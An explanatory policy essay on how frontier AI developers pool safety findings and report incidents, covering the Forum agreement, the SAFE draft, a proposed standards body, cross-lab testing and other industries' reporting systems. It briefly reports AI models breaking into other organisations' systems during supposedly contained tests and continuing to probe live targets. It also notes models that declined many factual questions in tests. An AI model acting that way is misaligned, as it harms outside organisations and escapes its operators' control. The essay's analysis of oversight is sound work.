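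The agreement is deliberately narrow and concentrates on national security and public safety. So it would clearly cover a new way of getting weapon instructions out of a model, but probably not evidence that a model encourages users' delusions. The Forum argues that the narrow scope brings together the teams that work on the same risks and spares them irrelevant reports.

Lawfare points out that the Forum includes every major frontier developer except xAI, but has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. The Forum said in February 2026 that it intended to pilot sharing with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on this.

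### A draft exchange for incidents involving AI agents

SAFE was prompted by incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in July 2026, in which their models attacked other organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be contained. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia and others launched that month, published the proposal on 4 August. By then the alliance had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among them. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore have no duty to report such incidents under the scheme. Hugging Face, one of the organisations attacked, helped to draft it.

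According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report cases such as an AI system getting into someone else's system without permission, exposing confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses. Members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days "when appropriate" and report on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive adds that they would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data.

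These duties are easier to enforce than a duty to report findings because they concern events. A company may notice that an agent has entered its systems, and can then ask why the developer didn't report it to SAFE. The draft also makes intent irrelevant, so a developer can't justify staying silent by saying that its agent believed it was in a simulation. But a near miss has no victim to notice it, and the scheme may not cover a weakness that a red team finds and fixes before anything goes wrong.

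The 30-day public report is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints, so when a report is missing, readers won't know whether the member is protecting an investigation or hiding something embarrassing. This kind of uncertainty lets managers in Dye's model keep bad news to themselves.

A larger problem is that SAFE offers no formal safe harbour, a rule that protects those who report from being punished or sued for what they disclose. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and warns that plaintiffs could demand the records SAFE tells members to keep. Suppose a developer would lose 100 in court if the victim of an incident learned the full story, and the victim has a 20% chance of learning it without a report. Reporting then raises the developer's expected loss from 20 to 100,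 so honesty is worthwhile only if the penalty for not reporting is more than 80.

If damages for promptly reported incidents were capped at 15, reporting would cost less on average than staying silent. Victims would get 15 every time instead of 100 a fifth of the time. They would receive 5 less on average but would always learn that they had been attacked, which is probably worth more than that to most of them. Members could agree to such a cap among themselves by contract, but only a legislature could extend it to victims outside the alliance.

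Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios there had been very little pushback and people wanted to share. Nvidia helped write the proposal, though, and companies risk little by welcoming a draft. The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation in September, which gives it a more neutral host. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) still called SAFE a proposed framework then, and searches up to December found no sign that anyone had adopted it.

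### A standards body without a regulator behind it

In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with a standards body without government oversight. OpenAI had already confirmed that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify independent auditors, according to a summary by Li Jia for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

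Certified auditors could look for what a developer has left out, which is nobody's job under the Forum's agreement or SAFE. But the developers would control the body that certifies the auditors, and might also pay them. An auditor that depended on three clients for its certificate and its income would have little reason to find much wrong. Fixed fees would help, as would letting people outside the industry appoint the auditors.

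The companies modelled the plan on FINRA, which regulates US stockbrokers. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that FINRA can discipline and expel members, while the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and reviews its rules. The law requires most US brokers to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a firm's business. Expulsion from the Standards Authority would hurt a company only if customers, insurers or governments cared about membership. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Authority's enforcement powers had not been set out.

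The companies originally wanted federal oversight. In mid-2026, Lawfare described a proposal, then under White House review, for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. That effort stalled because it lacked support inside the administration.

Competitors have reason to worry about who writes the rules. According to Li, the Authority would set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation, and Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be included in the first round. Those developers would avoid the costs at first, but might later have to meet standards that their rivals had designed. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His concern fits the earlier example of an outsider that accepts bad terms because staying out has become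 worse.

### When two rivals tested each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic took a different approach in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. This meant neither company had to trust the other to report flaws in its own models.

Some of the results were unflattering to the company that published them, which makes them easier to believe. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most of its tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, whereas OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often but also made more things up.

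Still, the exercise covered only models already available to the public. It revealed nothing directly about unreleased models or about weaknesses either company had found earlier and kept to itself. Each company also chose its own tests, so a developer could learn about weaknesses it had missed only where its rival chose to test. Access also depended on goodwill. Anthropic later withdrew access to Claude from another team at OpenAI over an alleged breach of Anthropic's commercial terms, though OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba said this was unrelated to the joint tests.

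A standing version could have each member test the others' models before release, on a fixed schedule and inside a secure facility. The host would learn what the rival found, and the Tester could compare those findings with what the host had already reported. This comparison would provide the independent evidence that honest reporting schemes need, but it would require letting competitors handle one another's newest models.

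Outside researchers could provide more such evidence, but reporting a flaw can expose them to legal risk. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes legal protection for good-faith research and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every affected developer. Developers might conceal less if they knew that someone else was likely to find the same weakness and that their competitors would receive the report.

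### What other industries' reporting systems have achieved

The closest comparison is cybersecurity, where the record is mixed. Since 2016 the US government has run Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which companies and agencies exchange indicators, or signs, of cyberattacks. In June 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing, though about 190 had signed up to receive indicators. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2020 that many reports lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. In 2024 the same office reported that participation had more than halved between 2020 and 2022 and the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93%, largely because one major contributor had stopped sharing.

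Those who shared had legal protection throughout, so protection alone evidently doesn't produce contributions. The pattern fits the free-riding problem well, since members received the same information whether or not they contributed. It also shows why you can learn little about a pool from its membership figures, because a pool that lists six developers could depend on one or two of them.

Aviation has done much better. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which SAFE's designers cite as their model, receives more than 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers and others. The Federal Aviation Administration started the programme in 1975 but handed the reports to NASA the following year, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes names before analysing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation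 within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

The reporter's payoffs differ from a developer's. The reporter is a person who gains protection from possible punishment, and the report gives no advantage to a competitor. Reports are also easier to anonymize among hundreds of thousands of pilots than in a pool of six developers, where members could often guess which model a report described.

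Nuclear power resembles AI more closely in this respect, because it has few operators and an accident at one can bring regulation on all of them. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and all of them joined. Its teams inspect members' plants and keep the detailed results confidential, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premiums. This voluntary pool has audits and penalties, but it also works alongside a government regulator that can shut plants down, so its success is weak evidence for self-regulation alone.

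Compulsory reporting can fail badly too. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated that 12% of the events that harmed Medicare patients in hospital fell under a state reporting requirement, and that hospitals had reported only 1% of all harmful events. Most of the unreported events had never entered the hospitals' records. Staff often hadn't recognised them as reportable, so heavier penalties for concealment would have left much of the problem unsolved.

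Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, draw lessons for AI from nine case studies in safety-critical industries. They compare who sends and receives reports, which events count, whether harm must already have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report is made. They consider it important to the design whether reports go to a regulator or to an agency without enforcement powers, and the aviation programme's early history suggests they are right.

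### Antitrust, liability and reporting duties

Antitrust law could make some of the model's best tools risky to use. Felstead groups the legal concerns under limits on output, division of markets and exchange of information. Sharing jailbreaks among competitors mainly raises concerns about exchange of information. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to cause trouble, because technical details of threats differ from prices and business plans. The efficient terms described earlier go beyond sharing technical details, since they involve payments between competitors and sometimes deny a competitor access to fixes. A court might see that denial as a boycott. An agreement to slow development would limit output directly.

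*Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust as the central legal limit on private governance of AI. The Forum spent a year with members' lawyers on the scope of its agreement, which may partly explain why the published terms contain no payments or sanctions. A pool could reduce its antitrust risk by leaving admission and fees to an independent administrator. It could also register as a joint research venture, because a US law would then let private plaintiffs recover only their actual losses instead of triple.

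The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers stronger protection. It shields companies from lawsuits over sharing signs of cyberattacks in the approved way, exempts such sharing from antitrust law and keeps the information out of public records requests. A method of hijacking an AI agent might qualify as a security vulnerability under the Act. Evidence that a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen probably would not, because it doesn't involve an attack on a computer. Congress also let the Act lapse for six weeks in late 2025 before reviving it temporarily, and a developer that expects its protection to expire has less reason to start sharing.

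Incident-reporting laws make silence less attractive to developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from January 2027, allows 72 hours. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay, and the accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

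The maximum penalties differ widely. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation. If half of all concealed incidents came to light, that fine would deter a developer only when concealment was worth less than $500,000. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the threshold would be €300 million at the same detection rate.

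All three laws mainly cover incidents, so they would not usually cover a weakness that a red team finds and fixes before release. The EU code comes closest to requiring developers to disclose findings, because those that sign it must give regulators a report on their safety tests when they release a model. But the report does not go to other developers, and Meta refused to sign the code.

Duties to report to regulators can also discourage voluntary sharing. The Forum's issue brief warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part exposes them to such a duty. A message to the pool proves that a developer knew about a problem on a certain date, which could start a legal deadline or help a plaintiff. Legislators can avoid this by treating messages to the pool differently from reports to regulators. The 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, for instance, requires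 reports but bars plaintiffs from using them as evidence.

### Whether to make pooling compulsory

Supporters of voluntary pooling argue that people share better information when they don't fear punishment. The Forum argues that voluntary channels suit near misses and early warnings, which are hard to define in a statute and might never reach a regulator. Voluntary schemes can also change quickly when a new kind of weakness appears. They already exist, whereas Congress had passed no comparable law for AI.

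Critics reply that companies share findings when they lose little by doing so and withhold the rest. A voluntary pool also can't bind a developer that never joins, though that developer still benefits from the others' testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, objects to letting companies define safety on their own terms. It proposes binding federal standards that could rise but never fall, and the whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

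The theory adds a more precise argument for compulsion, since honest terms can waste less when members can't refuse them. The case for compulsion is much stronger for common safety tests than for trade in individual fixes. In the earlier example of two developers exchanging a fix, compulsion would add only about 5% to the expected gain. For a test suite open to all of 100 developers, it would make a purchase nearly certain that would otherwise almost never happen.

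But a law that forces developers to join doesn't make them honest. In simulations by Ni and colleagues, compulsory sharing without rewards for accuracy was barely better than no sharing, and the hospital figures are consistent with this. Compulsion also wouldn't solve the earlier problem of telling severe findings from minor ones, and a duty to disclose might lead developers to test less.

The case for compulsion is therefore strongest for things that someone else can check. A regulator can verify that a developer carried out a minimum amount of testing and gave an outside tester access to its models. It will also learn of many incidents from the victims. It can't verify what a red team noticed but never wrote down, so a duty to report every finding would be largely unenforceable. Such findings seem better suited to a protected voluntary channel run by a body that can't punish the sender.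 Access for outside testers would make concealment less likely to succeed.
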